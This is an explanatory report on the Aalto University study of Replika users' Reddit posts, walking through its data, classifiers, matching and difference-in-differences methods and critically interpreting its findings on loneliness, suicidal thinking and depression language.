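# The Aalto University study of AI companions and loneliness

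## The study, Replika and the question of loneliness

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, confidant or partner. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the public Reddit posts of 1,984 users of Replika, one of the best-known companions, from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking rose in these posts relative to those of similar Reddit users, and in separate interviews some companion users described withdrawing from other people. In Aalto University's press release, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers stress that the findings do not definitively show whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

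Researchers from three universities worked on the Aalto study. Yunhao Yuan, a doctoral researcher, and Talayeh Aledavood, a lecturer, are at Aalto University in Finland. Jiaxun Zhang and Koustuv Saha are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Renwen Zhang is at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Yuan did most of the research as a visitor in Illinois, with funding from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT).

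The paper exists in more than one version, so accounts of it differ in small ways. The team posted the first on 26 September 2025 and a revision on 1 February 2026. The first version compared Replika users with people from forums about Amazon's and Google's voice assistants, and with people from general forums who had not posted about AI assistants. The revision added a third comparison group, from forums about ChatGPT-type chatbots, and raised the number of interviews from 15 to 18. The new group made the test harder to pass, because ChatGPT users are a better match than voice assistant users for people who hold long typed conversations with a machine.

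The abstract also changed. The first version listed more emotional wording and better readability among the changes in Replika users' writing. The abstract of the published version, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), omits both and adds depression to the list of things that increased. The peer-reviewed paper came out on 13 April 2026, the opening day of CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, which ran in Barcelona until 17 April. According to HIIT's reprint, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Aalto put its press release online on 7 April, but Tiwari (2026) had already quoted from it on 5 April in *AI chatbots may pull users away from human relationships*.

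### Replika and the people who use it

Replika is a phone and web app from the company Luka. Eugenia Kuyda, a former journalist, founded it in 2017. She stepped down as chief executive in early 2025, and Dmytro Klochko has led it since, according to MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026).

People mostly open ChatGPT to get something done, but they use Replika for the conversation itself. The user sets up a character, adjusts its personality and talks to it by text or voice. The app stores details from earlier conversations and sometimes sends the first message. The character can be a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner, and some people try all three. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one Reddit user who did this and liked the partner best because they could say anything freely to it. Another user wrote that over a year, a companion named Angel had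 become an assistant and a close friend, "real to me, even if not tangible".

Much of the appeal comes from design choices common to companion apps. In Scientific American, the public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius notes that companions convey empathy by agreeing with users, recalling points from earlier chats and asking questions, always with enthusiasm. She sees a risk that users will come to depend on validation that is available 24 hours a day. The company also controls the character and can alter it. Yuan and colleagues note that many users were distressed when Luka abruptly removed erotic role-play from Replika. In 2026, Luka rebuilt the whole app as Replika 2.0, with lifelike 3D avatars, video calls and a new memory system. The Reddit posts in the Aalto study predate the rebuild, so its results concern an older, plainer version of the app.

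MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* summarises a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions of various kinds, which suggests that the typical user is not a lonely person who talks to an app all night. Only 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Some 42% logged on a few times a week and 15% every day, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. The people in the Aalto study are probably more engaged than these users, because they cared enough about the app to write about it in public. Yuan and colleagues also expect such users to be more engaged than average.

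Replika's own latest figure is more than 42 million users worldwide, which includes both people who talk to their Replika every week and people who opened the app once. Active use is far lower. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reported the company's figure of 2 million active users, 500,000 of them paying. A rough outside estimate for 2026, in AppGoblin's *Replika*, is about 273,000 monthly active users on Android alone, against more than 20 million installs. So tens of millions of people have probably tried Replika, while the number who use it in a given month may be anywhere from several hundred thousand to a few million.

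The company has its own answer to the Aalto team's question. A month after the Barcelona conference, Klochko (2026) wrote in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* that researchers had found "again and again" that Replika deepens human connection and does not replace it. The evidence he gives is two quotations from individual users, taken from academic papers published in 2020 and 2023. These are good evidence that some people feel helped, but they cannot show how common that is or whether the same people would have felt better anyway. Klochko does not mention the Aalto study.

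### What loneliness is and how questionnaires measure it

Yuan and colleagues define loneliness as distress over the perceived absence of meaningful relationships, as opposed to physical isolation. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* adopts an older definition from the psychologist Letitia Anne Peplau and her colleagues, who described loneliness as the unpleasant experience that arises when a person's relationships fall short in some important way, in number or in quality. Social isolation concerns the facts of someone's life, such as how many people they see and how often. A person can be lonely or isolated without being both, like a student who feels lonely in a crowded dormitory or a widower who lives alone and likes it.

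Isolation and loneliness can easily move in opposite directions when people use AI companions. Suppose a woman finds her Replika so satisfying that she stops calling her friends. She is now more isolated, but she may well feel less lonely, at least for a while. Whether a study showed benefit or harm would depend on whether it measured only her loneliness or only her phone calls. Claims that companions "pull people away" from others and that they "increase loneliness" therefore need separate evidence, though people often treat them as the same claim.

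Researchers usually measure loneliness by asking people about it. A standard tool is the loneliness scale from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which has 20 questions in its full form and three in its shortest. The short form asks how often a person feels that they lack companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. None of the three questions uses the word "lonely". Each answer scores one point for "hardly ever", two for "some of the time" or three for "often", so totals run from 3 to 9. Scores on the short form track those on the full form fairly well. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* cites a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

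The total is more trustworthy than any label that researchers attach to it. Take someone who answers "some of the time" to all three questions and so scores 6. By the rule in *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden*, where 6 to 9 counts as lonely, this person is lonely. Other studies draw the line above 4 or above 6, the two most frequent choices according to *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression*, and under the stricter of these the same person is not lonely. A headline about the percentage of companion users who "are lonely" can thus change a good deal with no change in anybody's answers. Comparisons of average scores avoid this problem, provided that both groups answered the same version. (The Japanese version has four answer options, and its totals run up to 12.)

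The Reddit users in the Aalto study filled in no questionnaire, so the researchers relied on loneliness language, the share of a person's posts and comments that a text classifier labels as lonely. They did ask their interviewees the three UCLA questions. In the first version of the paper, the 15 interviewees averaged 2.27, 2.20 and 2.33 points on these questions, a total of 6.8 out of 9. The researchers call this level moderate, and most of the usual cut-offs would class it as lonely. But the interviewees were already using companions when they answered, so we can't tell from the score whether they had been just as lonely on the day they installed the app.

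### Why lonelier users do not settle the matter

Loneliness may lead people to use AI companions. If it does, Replika users will be lonelier than other people even if the app has no effect on them or helps a little. This is called reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. In the same way, a survey might find that people who took a headache tablet today had more headaches than people who took none, because the headaches led them to take the tablets.

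One of the posts paraphrased in the Aalto study describes a likely case. The writer had been losing friends, was living on a fixed income and found that the loneliness was "driving me a bit crazy". The person asked the forum whether Replika could help and whether it was worth the cost.

Yuan and colleagues compared people with their own past, which removes part of the difficulty, because someone who was equally lonely before and after adds nothing to the measured rise. But something else may have changed in a person's life at about the time they took up the app. Suppose a man's partner leaves him in March, he installs Replika in April, and over the summer he writes lonelier posts than he did the year before. The breakup led to both the installation and the loneliness, so the comparison shows an increase that the app did not cause. Researchers call the breakup a confounder, meaning something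 that affects both who uses a companion and how lonely they become, and whose influence can therefore be mistaken for an effect of use. This example is plausible because the interviewees often said they had turned to companions in periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown.

Confounding can also make an app look better than it is. Many people who install a companion app at their lowest point would have recovered somewhat without it, but in a simple before-and-after comparison their recovery would look like an effect of the app. Reverse causation can also occur alongside a real effect of the app. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and that use may then make them lonelier, much as taking headache tablets too often can cause headaches. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults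 in four English-speaking countries in which both effects seemed to occur.

The most dependable way to separate these possibilities is random assignment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and randomly assigned each of them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or a single day. Random assignment probably put similar proportions of people who had just been through a breakup, or had been lonely since childhood, in each group, along with people whose troubles no researcher had thought to ask about. The fourteen-day group then reported less loneliness than the one-day group, and the natural explanation is the longer abstention. The main alternative is that the groups differed by chance, and statistical tests can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that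 large. The result does not carry over directly to Replika, since most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

The people in the Aalto study chose to use Replika rather than being assigned to it, and their Reddit posts only partly explain why. Yuan and colleagues therefore had to find other Reddit users similar enough to suggest how the Replika users' year might have gone without the app. The researchers acknowledge that this matching can miss life events and changes in people's offline social lives, and that the study "cannot establish a true causality".

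## How the Reddit comparison was built

Reddit keeps no record of who uses Replika, so Yuan and colleagues inferred from people's posts who used the app and roughly when they had started. They began with every available post in r/replika, a Reddit forum about the app, from 1 January 2023 to 1 February 2025, a total of 47,923 posts by 10,643 people.

Posting there does not prove that someone uses Replika, because people who are only curious about the app or hostile to it can post there too. The team therefore listed the 100 most frequent phrases of two to four words and read them for signs of use. All the phrases that indicated use contained "my Replika" or "my Rep". The 3,451 people who wrote one of these phrases, about a third of the total, became the study's Replika users.

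Few people would write "my Replika" about an app they had never opened, so the rule probably includes few non-users. But it excludes many real users, such as those who refer to their companion only by name or never post about it. Koustuv Saha had accepted a similar trade-off in an earlier study of students on Reddit after a death on their campus. In *A Social Media Based Examination of the Effects of Counseling Recommendations*, Saha, Weber and De Choudhury (2018) counted students as having seen a counselling notice only if they had commented on it. This missed students who read the notice without commenting, but ensured that everyone counted had seen it.

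Each Replika user's start date is the day they first posted or commented in any of seven Replika forums, such as r/replika, r/ReplikaOfficial and r/ILoveMyReplika. The team then collected everything the person had written on Reddit, on any topic, in the year before and the year after that date. Every user therefore has at least one post or comment in the Replika forums in the later year and none in the earlier one.

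### What "two years" means

Aalto University's press release describes the study as looking at people "over a two-year period", which is the length of each person's Reddit record. The first year comes before the start date, so the study covers at most one year of companion use as the study defines it.

The start date also only approximates the day someone began using the app. The press release describes it as the point when people first mentioned using the companion, but in the paper it is their first post or comment of any kind in a Replika forum. If the person who wrote that Angel had been a companion for the past year was posting in a Replika forum for the first time, that whole year falls into the "before" period. The person who asked whether Replika was worth the cost may instead have a start date some weeks before they installed it.

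The data also don't show how much anyone used Replika. Someone who deleted the app after two weeks counts the same as someone who talked to it every evening for a year. Some people's second year of posts must also be incomplete. The September 2025 version of the paper already had the same matched Replika users as the revision, so anyone who joined the forums after late September 2024 could not yet have had a full year of later posts.

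### The comparison groups

Language about loneliness might become more common across Reddit for reasons unrelated to Replika, such as a hard winter or a recession. The researchers needed other people's posts to measure any such general change.

One group came from r/amazonalexa and r/googleassistant, forums about Amazon's and Google's voice assistants. It began with 13,016 people and 22.3 million posts and comments, and the team took each person's posts from the year before and the year after their activity in those forums. If people tend to write differently after taking up any AI assistant, the change should appear in this group too. The group from the ChatGPT-type forums provides the same check for people who type to a chatbot.

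The third group began with 17,191 people who had posted in r/aww, a forum for pictures of cute animals, or r/movies, and had not posted about AI assistants. As far as the researchers knew, these people had never taken up an assistant, so they had no start date to divide their posts into before and after. The researchers gave each of them a made-up start date, called a placebo date. They chose these dates to follow the pattern of the real start dates, and each had to fall on a day when the person had posted or commented. This left 10,055 people with 21.4 million posts and comments.

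The pattern of dates matters because outside events could also make the groups differ. If unusually many Replika users started in one January but the placebo dates were spread evenly over the calendar, the two groups' "after" years would contain different holidays and news, and a gap between the groups might reflect only that. The team checked the match with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.006, meaning that on any given day, the share of Replika users who had reached their start date was within 0.6 percentage points of the share of the no-AI group who had reached their placebo date.

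### From posts to measures

The researchers reduced each person's writing to 20 measures of emotion, behaviour on Reddit and style of thought. The measure most relevant to this report is loneliness language.

To measure loneliness in the posts, the Aalto team trained a support vector machine, a standard and fairly simple kind of text classifier. In its basic form, it gives a weight to every word and every run of two or three words, positive if the phrase points to loneliness and negative if it points the other way. It adds up the weights in a post and labels the post lonely if the total passes a threshold. The weights come from posts that people have already labelled. The team's classifier correctly labelled about 90% of the posts held back from training.

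The examples came from a dataset of Reddit posts, each at least 25 words long, that Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built for *Many Ways to Be Lonely*. The dataset draws on four forums, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as data from r/lonely. Jiang and colleagues looked for lonely posts in r/lonely and r/loneliness, and in r/college and r/youngadults, where they picked out posts with words such as "alone" or "left out". Three trained assistants read each post, and it stayed in the lonely set only if most of them agreed that the writer was disclosing loneliness. For the non-lonely set, the researchers took posts from r/college and r/youngadults without any of those words and had three paid online workers check each one. Each set had about 3,000 posts in the end.

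This history affects what "lonely" means in the Aalto study. The classifier learned to tell disclosures of loneliness from other posts in forums for students and young adults. The Aalto team then applied it to posts on any topic, including comments much shorter than 25 words. The lonely set could also include posts by people who were getting over their loneliness. One of its categories is for posts that offer support to others, and the example Jiang and colleagues give is "I joined a book club and feel less lonely now". A rise in loneliness language therefore means that people talk about being lonely more often, which is probably related to feeling lonelier but is not the same.

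For depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking, the team reused classifiers of the same type from Saha's earlier research. *Psychosocial Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Saha, Torous and colleagues, 2020) explains how they work. The researchers labelled the training posts by forum, not individually. Posts from r/depression served as examples of depression, and the other three classifiers used posts from r/anxiety, r/stress and r/SuicideWatch in the same way. The examples of ordinary writing were 20 million posts from 20 popular forums. These included r/aww and r/movies, where the Aalto team later found its no-AI group, so that group's usual style of posting is close to what the classifiers treat as free of distress.

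In one outside check of these classifiers, experts who judged tweets against the standard psychiatric criteria agreed with the labels 87% of the time. In another, agreement between the classifiers and human coders was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. But the classifiers apply the labels liberally. In *Social Media Discussions Predict Mental Health Consultations on College Campuses*, which the Aalto team cites in support of such measures, similar classifiers labelled 23% of the posts in one university's forum as showing depression and 42% as showing stress. These figures don't measure the proportion of students who were unwell. The labels became more common in the months before exams and less common around the holidays, so changes over time seem more informative than the levels.

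The grief measures instead use a list of the 2,357 words and two-word phrases most typical of bereavement forums. The list includes "loss" and "died", but also "thank", "hugs" and "beautiful". Saha, Weber and De Choudhury had compiled it by comparing over 50,000 posts from 15 such forums with general Reddit posts, and then linked its entries to an existing dictionary that rates words for pleasantness and emotional intensity. In the Aalto study, each person receives an average pleasantness score and an average intensity score for the grief-related words in their posts, with more weight on words distinctive of that person. Neither score measures how much someone grieves. A higher pleasantness score means that the person's grief-related vocabulary leans more towards "love" and "hope" than towards "pain". In the campus study, the researchers treated greater expression of grief as a sign of healthy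 coping, so a rise in these scores is not clearly bad.

For the remaining emotional and mental measures, the team mostly counted words. Software called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) sorts words into psychological categories, and the researchers calculated what share of each person's words expressed emotion, referred to other people, referred to time and so on. They also measured the length of sentences, the repetition of words and readability. For readability they used the Coleman–Liau index, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

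$$\text{CLI} = 0.0588L - 0.296S - 15.8$$

Here $L$ is the number of letters per 100 words and $S$ the number of sentences per 100 words. A text with 450 letters and 6 sentences per 100 words scores about 8.9, so a ninth-grader should be able to read it. Despite the name, a higher "readability" score means the text is harder to read.

The four behavioural measures are how often a person posted, how many days they were active, how widely their topics ranged, and how much they replied to others compared with starting their own threads. These cover only activity on Reddit, so a person who stopped seeing friends and spent the evenings commenting on films would look more sociable by some of them.

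### Matching similar people

To make the groups more alike, the researchers used propensity score matching, which compares people who were about equally likely, based on their recorded traits, to be in the Replika group.

They used four kinds of trait:

- activity on Reddit, such as the number of posts, comments and active days
- use of the 500 most common words in people's posts
- the LIWC word categories
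- earlier signs of distress, meaning the share of posts labelled as lonely, depressed, anxious, stressed or suicidal, together with the two grief scores

That makes well over 500 traits, and no two people will agree on all of them. The propensity score gets round this by boiling the traits down to a single number. The team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability $p$ that a person with traits $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_k$ belongs to the Replika group:

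$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

The weights $b$ come from the data. If Replika users tended to post more about relationships than other people did before their start dates, words about relationships would get a positive weight, and anyone who used them often would get a higher score. Two people can have the same score for different reasons, one because of their vocabulary and the other because they spend long hours on Reddit. Matching on the score makes the groups similar on average, but the individuals matched to each other can still differ.

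The researchers then divided the score range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal strata, so that everyone with a score between 0.30 and 0.31, for example, shared a stratum. They excluded people whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the mean, and dropped any stratum without at least five Replika users and five people from the comparison group. The 70 remaining strata held 1,984 Replika users, 5,849 people from the ChatGPT-type forums, 5,657 from the voice-assistant forums and 6,770 from the no-AI group.

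Yuan and colleagues chose strata as a compromise. They argue that matching each Replika user to one other person can introduce bias, while comparing unmatched groups gives results that vary too much. Yuan, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Mental Health Coping Stories on Social Media*, had used the same approach with Twitter users who engaged with stories about coping with mental illness. Signs of stress and depression went down in that study, so the method does not always produce bad results like the one for Replika.

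Only 57% of the original 3,451 Replika users remained in the final analysis. The filters tend to remove people whose scores are rare in the comparison groups, so they probably removed the Replika users who were least like other Reddit users. The results therefore describe the more typical Replika users, at least in how they wrote and how often they posted.

To check the matching, the team calculated the standardised mean difference for each trait, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If Replika users averaged 12 posts a month and the comparison group 10, with a standard deviation of 8, the standardised difference would be 2/8, or 0.25. The researchers regarded a trait as balanced if its difference was below 0.25. Matching reduced the largest difference on any trait from 0.42 to 0.23, just under the threshold, so every trait counted as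 balanced.

The researchers then calculated what they call the average treatment effect. They took the difference in outcomes between Replika users and comparison users within each stratum and averaged these differences, giving more weight to strata with more Replika users. For example, if one stratum had 30 Replika users and a difference of 2 points, and another had 10 Replika users and a difference of 6 points, the average would be (30 × 2 + 10 × 6) / 40, or 3 points.

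### Comparing changes rather than levels

Matching can only balance traits that the researchers recorded. Someone may have been lonely since childhood and never mentioned it on Reddit. The team's other method, difference-in-differences, deals with lasting differences of this kind by comparing how much each group changed. Here is an example with invented numbers for loneliness language:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
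| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika users | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 |
| Comparison group | 1.5% | 1.7% | +0.2 |
| Gap between them | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

In the second year, Replika users were 0.9 percentage points higher than people without Replika. But they were already 0.5 points higher before they started using the app, so the app cannot have caused that part of the gap. Replika users rose by 0.6 points between the two years, while people without Replika rose by 0.2. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second rise from the first, which gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points.

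Yuan and colleagues estimated this with a regression on daily data, running it separately for each comparison group. Written out in full, their equation is

$$y_{a,d} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_a + \beta_2 P_d + \beta_3 (T_a \times P_d) + \beta_4 d + s_a + \varepsilon_{a,d}$$

The outcome $y_{a,d}$ is the value of a measure, such as loneliness language, for person $a$ on day $d$, counted from the start date or placebo date. $T_a$ is 1 for Replika users and 0 for everyone else. $P_d$ is 0 before the start date and 1 from that day on, so a person's first post in a Replika forum counts as "after". The term $\beta_4 d$ allows for a steady drift over time, $s_a$ lets each matching stratum have its own level, and $\varepsilon_{a,d}$ is the variation the other terms don't explain.

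The quantity of interest is $\beta_3$, because $T_a \times P_d$ equals 1 only for Replika users after their start date. If we ignore the drift and the strata, the invented table gives $\beta_0 = 1.5$ for the comparison group's starting level, $\beta_1 = 0.5$ for the initial gap between the groups, $\beta_2 = 0.2$ for the change both groups shared, and $\beta_3 = 0.4$ for the extra change among Replika users. These add up to 2.6, the Replika users' level in the second year.

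Interpreting $\beta_3$ as an effect of Replika requires the parallel-trends assumption that, without the app, the Replika users' measure would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. The groups may start at different levels, but nothing other than the app may change the difference between them after the start date. A confounder that arrives at about the same time as the app, such as a breakup, would therefore bias the estimate, but a lifelong tendency to loneliness would not, because it raises the measure equally in both years.

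Nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe the same people's year without Replika. But researchers can check whether the groups were moving together beforehand. Yuan and colleagues plotted smoothed curves of the outcomes for the year before the start date, inspected them by eye, and saw no systematic divergence between the groups. This is useful evidence against the possibility that future Replika users had been growing lonelier for months before they joined a forum. It is much weaker evidence against sudden events, because a breakup two weeks before the start date would barely show in a smoothed curve covering a whole year.

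## What changed in Replika users' posts

Three of the 20 measures rose among Replika users relative to all three comparison groups and by both methods: loneliness language, signs of suicidal thinking, and the use of pronouns such as "I" and "you". The results for depression, stress and anxiety were less consistent. The table below gives the distress measures from Yuan and colleagues. Each cell shows the average treatment effect from the matched comparison as a percentage, followed by the difference-in-differences estimate.

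| Signs of | Against ChatGPT-type forums | Against voice-assistant forums | Against the no-AI group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | +91%; +0.58 | +106%; +0.58 | +63%; +0.44 |
| Suicidal thinking | +52%; +1.39 | +28%; +0.95 | +38%; +0.61 |
| Depression | +6%; +1.28 | −5% (n.s.); +1.83 | +15%; +1.67 |
| Stress | +2% (n.s.); +0.65 | −1% (n.s.); +1.35 | +10%; +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +2% (n.s.); +0.68 | −20%; +0.28 (n.s.) | +10% (n.s.); +0.54 |

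Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant, meaning chance remains a plausible explanation for them. With 20 measures and three comparison groups, a few differences would look significant by chance alone. The researchers therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which raises the standard of evidence for each test as the number of tests increases.

The two numbers in each cell are in different units. The average effects are relative differences. The paper also puts a percent sign on the difference-in-differences estimates, but they can't be percentage changes, because the estimate for sentence length against the ChatGPT-type group is −193%, and a sentence can't shrink by more than 100%. Most likely, the researchers multiplied the regression coefficients by 100. Loneliness language is measured as a share of posts, so 0.58 would then mean 0.58 percentage points, or about six more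 posts and comments expressing loneliness per thousand than Replika users would have written had they changed in the same way as the comparison group.

### Loneliness language fell in the other groups

Replika users' loneliness language hardly changed after they took up the app. The paper lists a before-to-after change of 0.03 for them, compared with −0.43 for the ChatGPT-type forums, −0.47 for the voice-assistant forums and −0.30 for the no-AI group. The 106% effect therefore does not mean that Replika users wrote about loneliness twice as often as before.

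Yuan and colleagues do not define the unit of these changes. They are probably proportions, so that 0.03 means a rise of 3% and −0.47 a fall of 47%. If 100 of every 10,000 posts in each group counted as lonely in the first year, the number in the second year would be 103 for Replika users and 53 for people from the voice-assistant forums. 103 is 94% more than 53, which is fairly close to the reported 106%. The same calculation gives 81% for the ChatGPT-type forums (reported as 91%) and 47% for the no-AI group (reported as 63%).

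The calculated results are too low each time, perhaps because the reported effects are weighted averages across the matching strata. But this reading also roughly fits most of the other measures. The clearest exception is word repetition. The calculation puts Replika users 24% below the ChatGPT-type group and 27% below the no-AI group, while the paper reports them as 3% and 0.6% above. Sentence length and the grief scores also fit poorly in the comparison with the ChatGPT-type group.

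If the reading is right, more than nine-tenths of the loneliness gap comes from the fall in the comparison groups. Yuan accurately says in Aalto University's press release that Replika users' posts contained more signals of loneliness than those of the comparison groups. But the release also reports "increased signs of distress in their online language", which many readers will take to mean that Replika users wrote about loneliness much more than before.

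The gap could still reflect harm. If Replika users' loneliness language would also have fallen by a third or a half without the app, then the app kept it high, and difference-in-differences correctly measures this as an increase. Whether this happened depends on why the comparison groups' loneliness language fell so steeply, which the researchers do not explain in their account of the results.

Out of every thousand posts and comments, Replika users probably wrote about 12 lonely ones in both years, while people from the voice-assistant forums went from about 12 to 6. These rough figures assume that the two groups started at the same level. The relative changes of +3% for Replika users and −47% for the voice-assistant group are 50 points apart, and the difference-in-differences estimate is 0.58 percentage points, which implies a starting level of about 1.2% of posts. The other two comparisons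 give about 1.3%.

### Signs of suicidal thinking rose among Replika users

The percentages for suicidal thinking are smaller than those for loneliness, but the result is more worrying. The figure for Replika users rose by 0.12, or 12% if these changes are proportions. The figure fell by 19% in the ChatGPT-type group, 10% in the voice-assistant group and 17% in the no-AI group. The rise among Replika users therefore accounts for about 40% to 55% of the gap between them and the other groups, compared with less than a tenth for loneliness. The absolute difference is also larger, at 6 to 14 extra posts per thousand.

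Some of these posts are by people who were not thinking of killing themselves. When Yuan and Saha applied the same classifier to Twitter, it labelled 6% of the comparison group's posts as suicidal. The researchers had found that group by searching for everyday words such as "music" and "movie", so most of those labels were probably wrong. The classifier was also trained on r/SuicideWatch, where many people write to support others, so it may well label a message comforting a suicidal stranger as suicidal.

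Such errors make the share of labelled posts a poor guide to how many people were suicidal. They matter less for the comparison over time, because the same classifier labelled the posts from both years. The errors could explain the whole rise only if they became more common among Replika users after their start date. That could happen if, for example, the users began to spend more time consoling people in Replika forums.

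### How a 106% increase can be a small effect

A percentage compares two averages and ignores how much individuals differ. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation. The first version of the Aalto paper gave a d for each result, including 0.19 and 0.14 for loneliness against its two comparison groups. Yuan and Saha describe a d of 0.20 as small. The revision's results table has no column for d, so its readers see the 106% without this context.

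The two figures are compatible because lonely posts are rare and probably unevenly spread, with most people writing hardly any in a year and a few writing a great many. If the standard deviation were 3.2 percentage points, the rough estimates above (averages of 1.2% for Replika users and 0.6% for the voice-assistant group) would give a d of only (1.2 − 0.6) / 3.2, or about 0.19, even though one average is double the other.

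If loneliness language followed a bell curve, a d of 0.19 would mean that a randomly chosen Replika user scored higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. Loneliness language surely doesn't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

The revision does give t-statistics, which divide a difference by its margin of uncertainty. For loneliness they run from 3.6 to 4.2, well above what chance would usually produce. But the same difference produces a larger t-statistic when more people are compared, and each comparison here involves more than 7,000. If the team ran ordinary t-tests on individuals, the standard conversion gives a d of about 0.1 for loneliness compared with each group, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for suicidal thinking. The differences would then be even smaller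 than the first version suggested.

Large percentages and small values of d often go together in Reddit data. In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan used a very similar regression to study what happens after users write a highly upvoted post. Over the next two weeks, these users' posts scored 57% higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and d was 0.14.

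A small average effect does not rule out serious harm to some people. The effect size (d) would be small if one Replika user in fifty became desperately lonely and the rest didn't change, or if everyone became very slightly lonelier. The published averages do not distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters a great deal in deciding how worried to be.

### Depression, stress and anxiety

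Signs of depression and stress each rose by about 8% among Replika users, and signs of anxiety by about 2%, if the changes are again read as proportions. In the voice-assistant group, signs of depression rose by 18%, stress by 11% and anxiety by 33%. So Replika users look no worse than the voice-assistant group. They look worse than the no-AI group on all three measures, though the difference in anxiety is not significant.

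The two methods give opposite results for depression when Replika users are compared with the voice-assistant group. The matched comparison puts Replika users 5% lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference-in-differences estimate puts them 1.83 percentage points higher, which is highly significant and the largest of the three depression estimates.

The two methods may disagree partly because they weight people differently. The matched comparison uses one average per person, so everyone within a stratum counts equally. The regression uses daily data, so someone who posts on 300 days presumably contributes far more than someone who posts on ten. If depression language rose mainly among the heaviest posters, the regression would reflect that rise much more strongly than the matched comparison. Yuan and colleagues do not discuss the disagreement.

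The evidence that depression increased is weaker than the evidence that suicidal thinking did. It comes mostly from the regression, which finds a significant increase relative to every comparison group. In the matched comparison, the increase is 15% relative to the no-AI group and 6% relative to the ChatGPT-type group, which is arguably the better match.

The paper also gives two values for that last figure, 3.05% in the text and 6.36% in the table. The t-statistic in the same row of the table is 3.05, so the researchers probably copied the number from the wrong column. The text also has the range of topics falling by 0.99% compared with the ChatGPT-type group, while the table has 0.36%. According to the text, the regression found no significant rise in emotional words compared with that group, but the table marks the rise as highly significant. The figures for loneliness and suicidal thinking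 are the same in the text and the table.

### Pronouns, grief and activity on Reddit

The third consistent result was an increase in what the researchers call interpersonal focus. It rose by 10% relative to the ChatGPT-type group and by 13% relative to each of the others, and the regression also showed an increase. Yuan was probably referring to this measure when he summarised the Reddit findings in the press release, saying that users' posts "increasingly revolved around their relationships".

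"Interpersonal focus" measures less than its name suggests. In Yuan and Saha's Twitter study, it is a count of pronouns, including "I" and "my" and impersonal ones such as "it". If the Aalto team used the same definition, the sentence "my Replika told me it missed me" would score highly. Everyone in the Replika group began posting in Replika forums during the second year, so some rise in such sentences was almost inevitable.

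A separate category, social context, includes words about friends and family, so it would be a more direct sign that people were writing about their relationships. Use of words in this category did not increase significantly relative to any group in the matched comparison. In the regression, it fell slightly but significantly relative to both the ChatGPT-type and voice-assistant groups.

Yuan and colleagues treat more interpersonal language as a good sign because earlier research links it to better psychological health. But a rise in pronouns could also be a bad sign. Yuan and Saha describe a study in which poets who died by suicide used more first-person singular pronouns and fewer social words than other poets.

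Replika users' grief-related words became more pleasant and more intense. Compared with the ChatGPT-type, voice-assistant and no-AI groups, the average effects were 2%, 16% and 7% for pleasantness and 3%, 18% and 8% for intensity. The regression confirms both increases against the two technology groups, but its estimates against the no-AI group are negative and not significant. The researchers suggest that companions can help people express and process difficult emotions. The scores fit that idea, but a change of tone can't show that anyone was coping better with a loss.

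The findings on social behaviour are mixed too. Replika users' ratio of replies to new threads rose by about 7% between the two years. This put them 18% below the voice-assistant group, whose ratio rose much more, and 9% above the no-AI group. In the matched comparison, they were 11% below the ChatGPT-type group, but the difference was not significant. The regression found a small but significant fall relative to that group.

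Every group posted more often. Replika users posted about 79% more often than in the year before, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT-type group, 25% in the voice-assistant group and 83% in the no-AI group. In the matched comparison, Replika users increased their posting by 18% more than the ChatGPT-type group, but in the regression their posting fell relative to that group's, by about 0.3 posts a day if the estimates are coefficients multiplied by 100.

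A group that starts at a lower level can have a larger percentage increase in posting but add fewer posts. For example, going from one post a day to two is a 100% increase, while going from four to six is only a 50% increase but adds one more post. Relative to the voice-assistant group, Replika users increased their posting on both measures, by 33% and by about half a post a day.

These results don't look much like people falling silent, at least on Reddit. Yuan and colleagues still see signs of "reduced outreach toward human ties" in the narrower range of topics Replika users wrote about. But the effects on that measure in their table are less than half a percent, and in the regression the range widens slightly relative to the no-AI group. A change this small is very weak evidence about anyone's friendships.

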